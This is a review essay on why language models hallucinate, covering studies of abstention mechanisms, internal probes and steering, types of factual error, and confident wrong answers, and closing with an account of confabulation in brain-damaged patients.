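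In Gemma 2, the same signal affects both whether the model abstains and how much it draws from the subject's name. This complicates the view, because a check entirely separate from recall would not interfere with it. When the model guesses about an unknown player, it may therefore be using a different process from the one it uses to recall a fact, as well as failing to hold back the answer.

Ferrando and colleagues also studied questions that the model answered when it could have abstained. They searched the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, for features that separated right answers from wrong ones before the answer began. The best one is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". It detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The model's hidden states therefore contained some information about whether the answer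 would be wrong, but the model answered anyway. A check that relied on this feature alone would also block many correct answers.

### Hallucination as a mistake at the output boundary

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, states the view in its most general form. The paper distinguishes output backed by evidence, such as a passage in the prompt or an explicit calculation, from output that rests only on patterns learned in training. Both kinds are useful, but on this account a hallucination is a classification error, in which a system releases output based only on learned patterns as if it were backed by evidence. Correcting the text afterwards leaves the error in place, so Hintsanen proposes checking output just before release.

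The proposed check is a program outside the model. It measures how well three sampled answers agree ($A$), how stable the answer is when the question is reworded ($P$), and what share of the answer's content words appear in the text supplied with the question ($C$). Each runs from 0 to 1, and together they give a "support deficit":

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

The program blocks the answer if $S$ is above 0.55, so the answer passes only if the three measures add up to at least 1.35.

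Hintsanen tried this on 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. Ten questions were answerable from the supplied text. The others had missing evidence, conflicting sources, related but unhelpful passages, or instructions to answer confidently. With no safeguard, GPT-4o-mini answered when it should have abstained on 38% of the 50 questions. The external check reduced this to 20%. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient reduced it to zero, but the model also abstained needlessly on one of the ten answerable questions.

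On the 50 questions, combining the instruction with the external check was no better than the instruction alone for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and it reduced hallucinations from three to two for GPT-3.5-turbo. These results hardly support the paper's conclusion that the two work best together. The instruction's success is more relevant to the view, because these models could evidently detect that the supplied text didn't settle the question, yet by default they often answered anyway.

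The external check failed most often when two sources contradicted each other. It let through seven wrong answers out of ten from both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models kept to one source, so their answers were consistent and used words from the text. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) add up to 1.39, which is enough to pass.

In a second test, the models received 100 questions with no supporting text, and the external check blocked between 98% and 100% of the answers. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, including any that were correct. The test therefore shows that the check reliably withholds answers when no source is available, but not that it separates knowledge from guesswork. Because the check is outside the model, neither test can show that a model contains a similar check of its own.

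### A model that answers by default

The most detailed evidence against abstention as a universal default comes from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026). The paper mainly studies Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Kazei asked whether the model's hidden state just before the first word of a reply shows whether it is about to abstain or give a wrong answer, which Kazei calls a "confabulation", and whether changing that state could turn one into the other.

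Many earlier tests mixed easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. In such a test, a probe can appear to detect ignorance when it only detects recent dates. Kazei therefore built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. It has 143 questions on well-known facts, 488 on events after the cutoff, and 153 on obscure facts that were probably in the training data but that the model was likely to get wrong. One of the obscure questions is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.

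Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly and 402 incorrectly, and abstained on 147. All the abstentions were on questions from after the cutoff, and they usually opened with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The model answered every earlier question and got 156 of them wrong. For example, it stated that Theodore Roosevelt was the 27th president of the United States (it was William Howard Taft) and that Jean-Pierre Jeunet directed *Three Colours: Blue* (it was Krzysztof Kieślowski).

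### What the probes added to the wording of the question

A question's wording alone can reveal a good deal about how a model will respond. Kazei therefore compared each probe with four classifiers that had no access to the hidden states. The first used the words and word pairs in the question. The second used simple measurements such as the question's length, the year it mentioned and the number of capitalised words. The third added the subject area, and the fourth added the category, which indicates how hard the question was meant to be. Only the probe's margin over the best of these classifiers counts as evidence about the model's internal state.

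| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstention or wrong answer?** | | | |
| Best prompt-only classifier | 82.0% | 67.6% | 93.6% |
| Probe | 89.4% | 83.9% | 95.8% |
| Margin, in percentage points | 7.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| **Correct or not?** | | | |
| Best prompt-only classifier | 80.0% | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| Probe | 82.4% | 89.7% | 94.3% |
| Margin, in percentage points | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

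The margins come from unrounded figures. Kazei could predict fairly well from the hidden state whether Qwen or Gemma was about to abstain. In Qwen, the margin rose to 9.6 points when Kazei used only questions from after the cutoff, so the signal was not just a reaction to dates. The probe added very little for predicting correctness, and on Qwen's obscure questions it did 2.5 points worse than the best prompt-only classifier. Small positive margins mean little, because Kazei reports the best result from any layer, and margins averaged about 0.6 points even with shuffled labels.

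The contrast between abstention and correctness is less secure than it appears in the table. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, and when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded them using web search, it agreed on 87%. With the new grades, the abstention probe's margin over the word-only classifier fell from 7.7 points to 3.9, while the correctness probe's margin rose from 6.0 to 9.8. Kazei also acknowledges errors in the questions. An automated audit of 400 post-cutoff questions flagged 22 as having wrong answers or false premises and another 43 as ambiguous.

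Llama's results changed on PopQA and TriviaQA, two older collections of factual questions. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, its correctness probe beat the best prompt-only classifier by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. Qwen's margins were 4.4 and 9.6. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left out the abstentions (20.8 and 17.7 points). When a Llama probe trained on one of the three question sets was tested on the others, it kept 81% of its advantage over always choosing the more common outcome. For Qwen and Gemma, that advantage disappeared on average. Small models therefore differ in whether they carry a general signal of correctness.

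### Pushing Qwen towards abstention

Kazei next tested whether the probe's direction could control Qwen's behaviour. The intervention shifted the hidden state of the prompt's last token once, before the model wrote anything. Each group contained 30 questions.

A push towards abstention, about as large as the hidden state itself, made 97% of the previously wrong answers begin with a typical abstaining phrase, but only 30% became real abstentions. For example, the model had originally said that Luis Llosa directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez*, which Jacques Audiard directed. After the push, its answer began "As of 2024" but still named the wrong director, Miguel Ángel Martínez. Kazei got a similar abstention rate, 37%, by forcing "As" as the first word of the reply without changing the hidden state.

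Pushing the hidden state in the opposite direction worked better. A push 1.2 times the size of the hidden state turned 77% of abstentions into wrong answers, while 93% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. Blocking abstention therefore uncovered no hidden knowledge and removed almost none of what the model had. Under this view, we would expect that result from a mechanism that controls whether the model answers.

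But the direction seems to control only the opening of the reply. If it also represented a judgement that the model lacked the fact, more of the replies with forced openings should have ended in abstention. Kazei concludes that the direction shows where the model commits to an opening, and that the process that chooses the opening happens somewhere earlier. Pushes along the direction for correctness had even less effect. The strongest push each way corrected 17% of the wrong answers, mostly the same ones, so there was no sign that the direction itself mattered.

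The results for the other models are less clear. In Gemma 2 2B, a push slightly smaller than the hidden state turned 40% of wrong answers into abstentions, while pushes in random directions did so for at most 20%. A push about six times the size of the hidden state raised the figure to 87%, though pushes that large may disrupt a model in other ways. Llama gave only 12 suitable wrong answers, too few for a firm result.

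### An abstention feature but no hallucination feature

Kazei also used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to see what made up the abstention direction in Qwen. Several features were tied to a cautious, formal style, with separate ones for hedging, apology and official language. The hedging feature was active on 82% of abstentions and 12% of wrong answers. Feature 2191, which corresponded to the opening word "As", was active on every abstention and 49% of wrong answers. Raising this feature alone changed the first word to a typical abstaining one in all 30 cases, but again only about a third of the full replies were abstentions.

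The same search found no equivalent for wrong answers. The features that best distinguished them reflected the topic or format of the question. The strongest responded to words about awards and was active on 22% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, probably because Qwen does badly on questions about old Academy Awards. Kazei concludes that a hallucination in this model is an ordinary attempt to answer when the model lacks the fact.

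This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Kazei searched one set of features at one layer, using an autoencoder trained on the base model rather than the chat model. The autoencoder accounted for only about half the variation in the hidden states, so a marker of hallucination could be in the other half. The marker could also be spread over many features or appear only after the model starts answering. The result doesn't settle whether individual neurons are specific to hallucination, which researchers have studied separately.

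### What post-training has to do with the default

Kazei contrasts Qwen with Claude and Gemma. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the formatting of a conversation activates a tendency to abstain, and recognising the subject suppresses it. Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default and abstain only when triggered, apparently by a sign that the question concerns something recent. A question about an obscure film from 1993 contains no such sign, so the model answers it as it would any other.

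These two defaults are supported by different kinds of evidence. Lindsey and colleagues traced connections between features, while Kazei inferred Qwen's default from its behaviour and from the failure to find a marker of hallucination. Nobody has traced the corresponding circuit in Qwen. Grouping Gemma with Claude is also questionable, because Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma abstained on only some questions about unknown entities.

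Still, the models differ widely in how often they abstain. Of the post-cutoff questions that each model failed to answer correctly, Qwen abstained on 37.4%, Gemma on 55.2% and Llama on 97.5%. On PopQA, which isn't limited to recent events, Llama abstained on 62.9% of questions and Qwen on 1.7%. Size doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B, which is larger than this Llama model, abstained on only 1.6%.

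Kazei attributes the gap to post-training. Meta has described a stage in Llama 3's training that finds questions the model answers confidently but wrongly and teaches it to decline them. Kazei found nothing similar in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. This is not quite right for Gemma 2, because Google's report describes training on examples of abstention to reduce hallucinations, as Ferrando and colleagues note. The published descriptions therefore fit the contrast between Llama and Qwen better than Gemma's position between them.

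Different post-training examples could produce different defaults. If post-training adds mostly questions with answers, and shows abstention only for recent events, the model can learn to answer unless it sees a recent date. If the examples also include many unfamiliar people and obscure facts, no single cue marks every case where it should abstain. It may then be simpler to learn a general tendency to abstain and suppress it for familiar subjects. Kazei suggests that such training might also sharpen a model's signal of correctness, which would account for Llama's large margins on PopQA and TriviaQA. A proper test would give one base model two different kinds of post-training and compare the results. Kazei has not done this, and accepts that the effects of model family and training method have not been separated.

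Even Llama's abstentions depended heavily on dates. Kazei's figures imply that it abstained on about 25 of the 57 pre-cutoff questions it failed, or 44%, compared with 97.5% of the post-cutoff ones. Its post-training may have broadened the check without making it a reliable test of whether the model knows the answer.

These results limit the view to models that have learned when to abstain. There is some evidence that Claude has a check that could have stopped it from naming the wrong paper for Karpathy, but Qwen may have had no relevant check to fail when it got the 27th president wrong. Saying that Qwen should have abstained describes how a good model would behave, but doesn't identify a process that went wrong inside Qwen.

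### How often current models guess

If post-training largely determines whether a model abstains, models with similar knowledge could differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of this called AA-Omniscience, which currently has 3,000 questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10 has a rate of 30 out of 40, or 75%.

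Leading models in late 2026 differ widely on this measure. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. In October, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's models had been among the most likely to guess a year earlier, when Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*.

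A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model has a good check. A model that abstained on every question would score 0%, and the lowest rate on the September leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. Judging the check also requires knowing how many correct answers the model withholds. GPT-6 Astra is a more informative example because, according to Artificial Analysis, its lower rate came without a loss of accuracy, whereas abstaining at random would have reduced accuracy. But it may also have known more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have hidden some of the correct answers lost to abstention, so the figures suggest a more selective check but don't prove it.

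## The view that hallucination is several different processes

On the third view, researchers disagree about hallucination because the word covers errors that arise in different ways, and a finding about one kind may not hold for another. The first two views each fit some errors better than others. "Portland" for Brenda Johnston looks like a guess that a working check would have stopped. A check based on familiarity would be unlikely to stop "Chicago" for Barack Obama, because the model has learned a lot about him.

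The case for this view is strongest if errors that read alike behave differently when researchers interfere with the model, try to detect the errors, or train the model to abstain. Cheang and colleagues tested all three.

### Errors that draw on the subject and errors that don't

They turned facts from the Wikidata database into 12,293 unfinished sentences and had both LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 complete them. The missing fact was always a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so the Obama example illustrates the idea but does not come from the data.

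Because the model associates Obama with Chicago, it may produce "Chicago" after "Barack Obama studied in the city of" as well as after "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Cheang and colleagues count the first completion as correct and the second as a hallucination, although the model uses the same association for both. (In fact Obama taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, so the example shows how easily the association misleads.)

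To find out which errors relied on the subject, they blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. When a model recalls a fact, attention carries information about the subject to the end of the prompt. Blocking that attention should therefore change the output a lot if the answer depends on the information, and only a little if it doesn't.

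They measured the change by Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ gives the probabilities before the block, $Q$ gives them afterwards, and $M$ is the average of the two, then

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if no token has a nonzero probability both with and without blocking. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If blocking changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, then $M$ is 0.7 and 0.3, and the divergence is about 0.147. If blocking changes them from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is about 0.002.

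Cheang and colleagues called a false answer an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's counts were 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. About one in six of LLaMA's errors and one in seven of Mistral's were associated.

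They then tested how well five detectors could separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. Three were probes of the model's internal activity. The other two used the probability of the answer and the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views.

| AUROC | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
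| Probe of attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe of the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

On LLaMA, the detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations but only between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated ones. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed gave AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.62, respectively.

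Hidden states at the end of the prompt suggest why. In the middle layers of LLaMA, information about the subject reaches the last token and makes its hidden state specific to that person. By layer 25, the hidden states for two correct answers had an average similarity of about 0.2 (on a scale where identical directions score 1), as did those for two associated hallucinations. For two unassociated hallucinations, the average was about 0.5, because little information about the subject had reached the last token. Unassociated hallucinations therefore have similar hidden states, which a probe can detect.

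The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to abstain. The training data combined 1,000 hallucinations of one kind, each paired with an abstaining reply, with 1,000 correct answers that the model was supposed to keep. After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model abstained on 82% of new unassociated ones. It abstained on 28% of associated hallucinations and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly, so it barely distinguished between the two. After training on associated hallucinations, it abstained on only 33% of new associated ones.

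The kind of error depended heavily on how well known the person was. For roughly the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. For the most-viewed group, 34% were unassociated hallucinations, 14% were associated, and 52% of answers were correct. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about 1% of errors in the least-viewed group and 29% in the most-viewed group. If people mostly ask chatbots about well-known subjects, associated hallucinations will be more common in everyday use than in this dataset.

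*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) supports this part of the case with controlled experiments on misleading correlations in training data. These correlations caused hallucinations that were often confident and that persisted in larger models and after models were trained to abstain. Common detection methods did not detect them reliably.

### How much of the result comes from the design

Cheang and colleagues chose the threshold that separates the two classes, and they split only the false answers, keeping all the correct ones together. Unless every correct answer has the same divergence, some fall below the average for correct answers, and by the same standard these would be "unassociated" too. Some of them are probably lucky guesses.

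The missing comparison is between unassociated hallucinations and correct answers with equally low divergence. If a probe could still tell these apart, unassociated hallucinations would have their own signature, and if it couldn't, it must have been detecting guesses. The score of 0.93 is compatible with either result. The counts also don't show that errors fall into two natural groups, since any threshold on a continuous measure produces two classes. A lower threshold would have put more errors in the associated class, and perhaps made that class easier to detect.

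The attention result is also partly built into the labels, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. They defined associated hallucinations by blocking attention, so attention to the subject should matter more for these errors. As independent support, they report that corrupting the hidden states of the subject or of the last token affects associated hallucinations about as much as correct answers, and unassociated ones much less. But the evidence from the subject's hidden states is not fully independent of the labels. Information can pass between tokens only through attention, so if blocking attention to the subject barely changes the output, the output can't depend much on the subject's hidden states either.

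The labels probably also favour confident errors. If a model gives one name a probability of 0.9, losing access to the subject can change its prediction a lot, whereas a prediction already spread over hundreds of common names may hardly change. This would make it less surprising that the answer's probability is useless for detecting associated hallucinations.

Popularity could explain much of the probes' success with unassociated hallucinations, since page views alone did nearly as well as the probes on LLaMA. Comparing hallucinations with correct answers about equally well-known people would help settle this, and the most-viewed group contains plenty of both for this comparison.

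The comparison between associated hallucinations and correct answers is more convincing, because page views separate these two groups no better than chance. It comes close to the fair test of a truth signal, in which the model draws on information about the subject in both cases but only one answer is true. The best probe reached 0.69 on LLaMA (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), which is too low for a reliable detector but clearly above chance, so the model's internal states differ between the two groups.

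Even this comparison may mix different kinds of error, because a model could guess a father's name from how the subject's name sounds, much as it guesses "Sweden" from a Swedish-sounding name. Blocking attention to the subject would remove that clue and might change the output a lot. The error would then count as associated, even though the model had learned nothing about that person.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

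An associated hallucination uses information about the subject, but that doesn't show the model had learned the right answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tests for that knowledge separately, using a method that builds on an earlier one called WACK, for "wrong answer despite having correct knowledge".

The researchers tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times after being given three worked examples. One answer used the most probable token at every step, and the other five used sampling with moderate randomness. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference answer and as unknown if none did. By this measure, about 66% of the facts in TriviaQA were known, compared with about 31% in Natural Questions, which is harder.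 Only 3% to 5% of questions had some answers that matched and some that didn't.

The researchers then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Some contained instructions to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant user, and some resembled ordinary requests for help. Another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who needed only half marks to pass a test. Between 4% and 6% of the known TriviaQA questions now got wrong answers, as did between 7% and 14% of those from Natural Questions. An instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" changed Llama's answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

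If the model only half knew some of these facts and got them right six times by luck, that would explain only a small part of the result. A question with a 90% chance of a right answer on each attempt will pass the test about 53% of the time, and otherwise it will almost always fall in the middle group. Only 3.4% of Llama's TriviaQA questions were in that group, so at most about 7% of its questions could be of this kind, and they would add well under one percentage point to an error rate of 5% or 6%. The smaller number of worked examples is harder to rule out as a cause. The new prompts contained one instead of three, so some of the errors may have come from that change and not from the new wording.

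Simhi and colleagues tested their division by adjusting the models' activity in the direction that separates correct answers from hallucinated ones. The adjustment cannot supply facts a model never learned, so it should mainly help with known facts. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports the division, but most errors on known questions remained. The small gains on unknown questions suggest that six attempts were not enough to detect everything the models knew, or that the adjustment produced some correct answers by luck.

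They next measured how certain the models were when they got known facts wrong, using three measures: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy, which reflects how widely repeated answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated correct answers from hallucinations in samples of equal size. Between 9% and 43% of the errors had certainty above the threshold. Multiplied by the error rates, this is between less than 1% and about 5% of the questions the models could answer. Such errors are uncommon, but methods that rely on uncertainty will miss them.

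In one test of Mistral, the threshold for calling an answer "certain" was a probability of only 0.5. The version trained to follow instructions was more extreme, and gave about 20% of its hallucinations a probability of 0.9 or higher.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, call these confident errors CHOKE, for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". They tested whether the same questions led to such errors under two introductions, the one about Alice and Bob and one in the voice of a child with a school project. To measure the overlap, they divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on either. For Llama on TriviaQA, with probability as the measure of certainty, the overlap was 27%, about what two lists of 100 questions would have if they shared 43. Random samples of hallucinations, equal in size to the lists, overlapped by less than 4%.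 The confident errors overlapped more than the random samples for all six models, on both datasets and with all three measures of certainty.

This is good evidence that confident errors on known questions are not just noise, but it doesn't show that they have a separate cause. A model's certainty about a question probably changes little between the two introductions, so choosing the most certain errors each time would tend to pick the same questions whatever caused the errors.

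The errors recurred much less across models. When two models both knew the relevant facts, the overlap between the questions they got wrong was only 9% to 16%, compared with 29% to 47% for one model under different introductions. The errors must therefore depend on how each model has learned or retrieves the facts as well as on the questions.

### How the right answer loses at the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) propose that in some of these cases a model may carry evidence for the right answer in its middle layers and still give another answer a higher score at the end.

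A model's final score for a token is called its logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable. If $z_{\text{right}}$ is the logit of the first token of the right answer and $z_{\text{rival}}$ is that of its strongest competitor, the selection margin is

$$M = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{rival}}$$

If the right token has a logit of 14 and its rival has 16, the margin is −2 and the rival is about seven times as probable. Each token has a fixed direction in the space of hidden states. Ruscio and Thompson call the extent to which the final hidden state points in that direction the token's support. The token's logit is its support multiplied by a constant.

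The study tested eight models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions each. When a model failed a question, the right token was counted as still readable inside the model if it scored higher in the middle and later layers than up to eight answers to similar questions. The right token was readable in 23% to 43% of failures, depending on the model and on which of three reading methods was used. A control probe trained on random labels found 10% to 15%. The three methods often disagreed about individual questions, and the right token was readable by all three in only 10% to 16% of failures, so the evidence that such cases exist is stronger than any particular estimate of how common they are.

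Next, they raised the right token's support to the median level in the model's own successful answers. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size did so in less than 1%. Lowering the rival's support to a typical level did so in only 3% to 8%. On these figures, the right answer usually lost because it had too little support.

The high success rate is weaker evidence of knowledge than it might seem, because the researchers had to know the right answer to make the change, and pushing a hidden state far enough towards almost any token will make the model choose that token. If they had raised the support for a wrong name to the same level, the model would presumably have chosen that name too. Ruscio and Thompson accept that the experiment doesn't identify the original cause of the error. They also found that failures with a readable answer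 were, if anything, harder to correct than failures without one. We would expect the opposite if readable answers had only just missed being chosen.

The account is also limited because only 30% to 38% of failures became completely correct answers after the change. Many names begin with the same token, and the model still has to produce the rest of the name.

In a stronger experiment, Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 questions per model that the model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. They copied the last token's hidden state, about three quarters of the way through the layers, from the successful run into the failing one. The correct first token then became the model's top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a successful run on a different question. So at least for these few questions, the model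 could retrieve the fact, and the format determined whether enough support for it reached the later layers. This fits Simhi and colleagues' finding that a new introduction can turn a reliable answer into a wrong one.

This paper's history is a reason for caution about dividing failures into separate kinds. An earlier version divided the models into two types, one limited by weak support for the answer and the other by strong rivals. But the code had applied a normalisation step twice, which distorted the final scores. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew the division after a corrected analysis, which also used different prompts and samples. In one model, raising the answer's support had seemed to do almost nothing in the earlier analysis, but in the new one it corrected the first token in 91% of failures.

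### Whether the proposed kinds are the same

If hallucinations fall into a few natural kinds, different tests should tend to find the same kinds. Two further classifications help test this. Kim and colleagues separate errors by whether any rephrasing of the question recovers the right answer. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) separates "stubborn" hallucinations, in which repeated answers agree, from "transient" ones, in which they vary.

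| | Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheang and colleagues | Does hiding the subject change the output more than for the average correct answer? | Associated | Unassociated |
| Simhi and colleagues | Does the model answer correctly six times out of six with a standard prompt? | Error despite knowledge | Error from ignorance, if it is never right |
| Kim and colleagues | Does any rephrasing recover the right answer? | Semantic illusion | Confabulation, unless the model expresses uncertainty |
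| Liew and colleagues | Do repeated answers agree on the falsehood? | Stubborn | Transient |

The categories these tests define overlap but don't coincide. Suppose a model answers "Chicago" in five samples when asked where Obama was born, but "Honolulu" when the question is rephrased. The error is associated, stubborn, and a semantic illusion. A common misconception may be as stubborn and as dependent on the subject, but no rephrasing will correct it if the model never learned the truth. An associated error is therefore not necessarily made despite knowledge, and neither kind is necessarily confident.

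Kim and colleagues take the term "semantic illusion" from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with about ten paraphrases of each question, and found that 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were what they call confabulations. They then evaluated hallucination-reduction methods that had no access to the paraphrases. Among the errors they detected, methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions but only 4% of the confabulations.

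This difference is useful in practice because rewording a question takes less work than looking up an answer, but it is weaker evidence about what the model knows. An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under even one wording. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of 30 paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Most of these facts would not count as known under Simhi and colleagues' much stricter test.

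Liew and colleagues tested whether confident errors can be detected from a model's internals. They selected questions on which five sampled answers agreed, so both the correct answers and the errors were consistent. They added a little noise to the input and measured how the gradient changed, where the gradient is the direction of weight change that would make the answer more probable. They expected the gradient to be stable for facts learned from many contexts and unstable for errors that rest on a few memorised examples. Across three datasets and two Llama models, the method separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78.

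That is better than most of the detectors in Cheang and colleagues' study did on associated hallucinations, so a strong signal may be missing from one set of hidden states but present elsewhere. But Liew and colleagues acknowledge that a true but rare fact may also rest on a few memorised examples, and their method may flag it as false. If so, the method detects thin support in the training data. By the same reasoning, it should classify a misconception that appears in thousands of different texts as true.

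Attempts to find these kinds of hallucination directly inside a model are at an early stage. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hallucinations on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, involve weak monitoring of misleading premises. It reports that those on NQ-Open, a set of plain factual questions, involve poor coordination between groups of features that retrieve facts. Part of this contrast may come from the very different kinds of question in the two datasets. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) tried to recover three proposed kinds of hallucination from the internal activity of the smallest version of GPT-2. One kind left a consistent trace in 19 of 20 runs, but a classifier largely failed to tell the three apart. The study leaves open whether they would be easier to separate in a larger model.

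## Types and causes of confabulation in patients

*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes two patients who acted on false beliefs. A retired psychiatrist, in hospital after an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall) burst near the front of her brain, believed she worked at the clinic. She repeatedly left her own therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. A young lawyer with limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of brain regions involved in memory, searched desperately for her files, convinced that a court was expecting her. Neither woman ever found the patients or judges she expected, but both kept acting as if they would.

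Most confabulations are harder to recognise. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report how two patients replied when a doctor asked how their illness had begun. A 67-year-old, who was confabulating, said that she had a sore throat so bad that she couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. A 33-year-old, who was describing the start of her meningitis, said that she woke with a severe headache, vomited, and couldn't keep her eyes open. Both answers sound like memories, and you can't tell from the wording which one is false. The same is true of many hallucinations by language models.

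Clinicians have argued for more than a century about whether confabulations have their own causes or are simply what a damaged memory produces.

### Why amnesia alone is not enough

Patients like these usually have amnesia, a severe loss of memory. Schnider (2003) notes in a review that early observers doubted that the patients with the worst memories confabulate most, because amnesia often occurs without confabulation. Later studies found no correlation between the severity of amnesia and confabulation.

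Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, compared 16 patients who could recall at most four words from a list after a delay. Six of them had acted on a confabulation at least once. One, a 58-year-old woman whose children were all adults, got up in the morning, packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy hadn't eaten yet and she had to look after him.

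The researchers showed the patients long series of pictures, nonsense designs and invented words, and asked them which items they had already seen. The six did no worse than the other ten, and some scored in the normal range. They had evidently stored new information, even though they couldn't recall it on request. A failure to store true memories therefore doesn't by itself explain why these six acted on false ones.

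### Two types, then four

The German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer proposed two kinds of confabulation in 1901. Patients produced "momentary" confabulations in conversation, apparently to hide a gap in memory and avoid embarrassment. "Fantastic" confabulations went far beyond what was needed to hide a gap. Berlyne kept this division in 1972, but described momentary confabulations as true memories displaced in time and always produced in response to questions.

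In 1987, Michael Kopelman proposed sorting confabulations by how they arise rather than what they contain. Provoked confabulations are responses to questions or memory tests, and spontaneous ones come without prompting. Kopelman found that patients recalling a story made errors similar to those healthy people made after a long delay. Psychiatric Times' *confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry* gives the reasoning behind this comparison, which is that all remembering involves some reconstruction, and reconstruction goes wrong when the memory is weak. On this view, provoked confabulation is a normal response to a poor memory, and only the spontaneous kind needs a special cause.

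Schnider and colleagues found good evidence against other researchers' view that spontaneous confabulation is just a more severe form of the provoked kind. If that view were right, patients who confabulate spontaneously should also make the most provoked errors. The team measured these errors by counting intrusions, which are words that a patient wrongly recalls as being on a list. The woman who packed her suitcase produced none. A 42-year-old woman who had been hit by a car produced 37, but she never confabulated in conversation or acted on a false belief. Each patient was worse than the other on one of the two measures, a pattern that neuropsychologists call a double dissociation.

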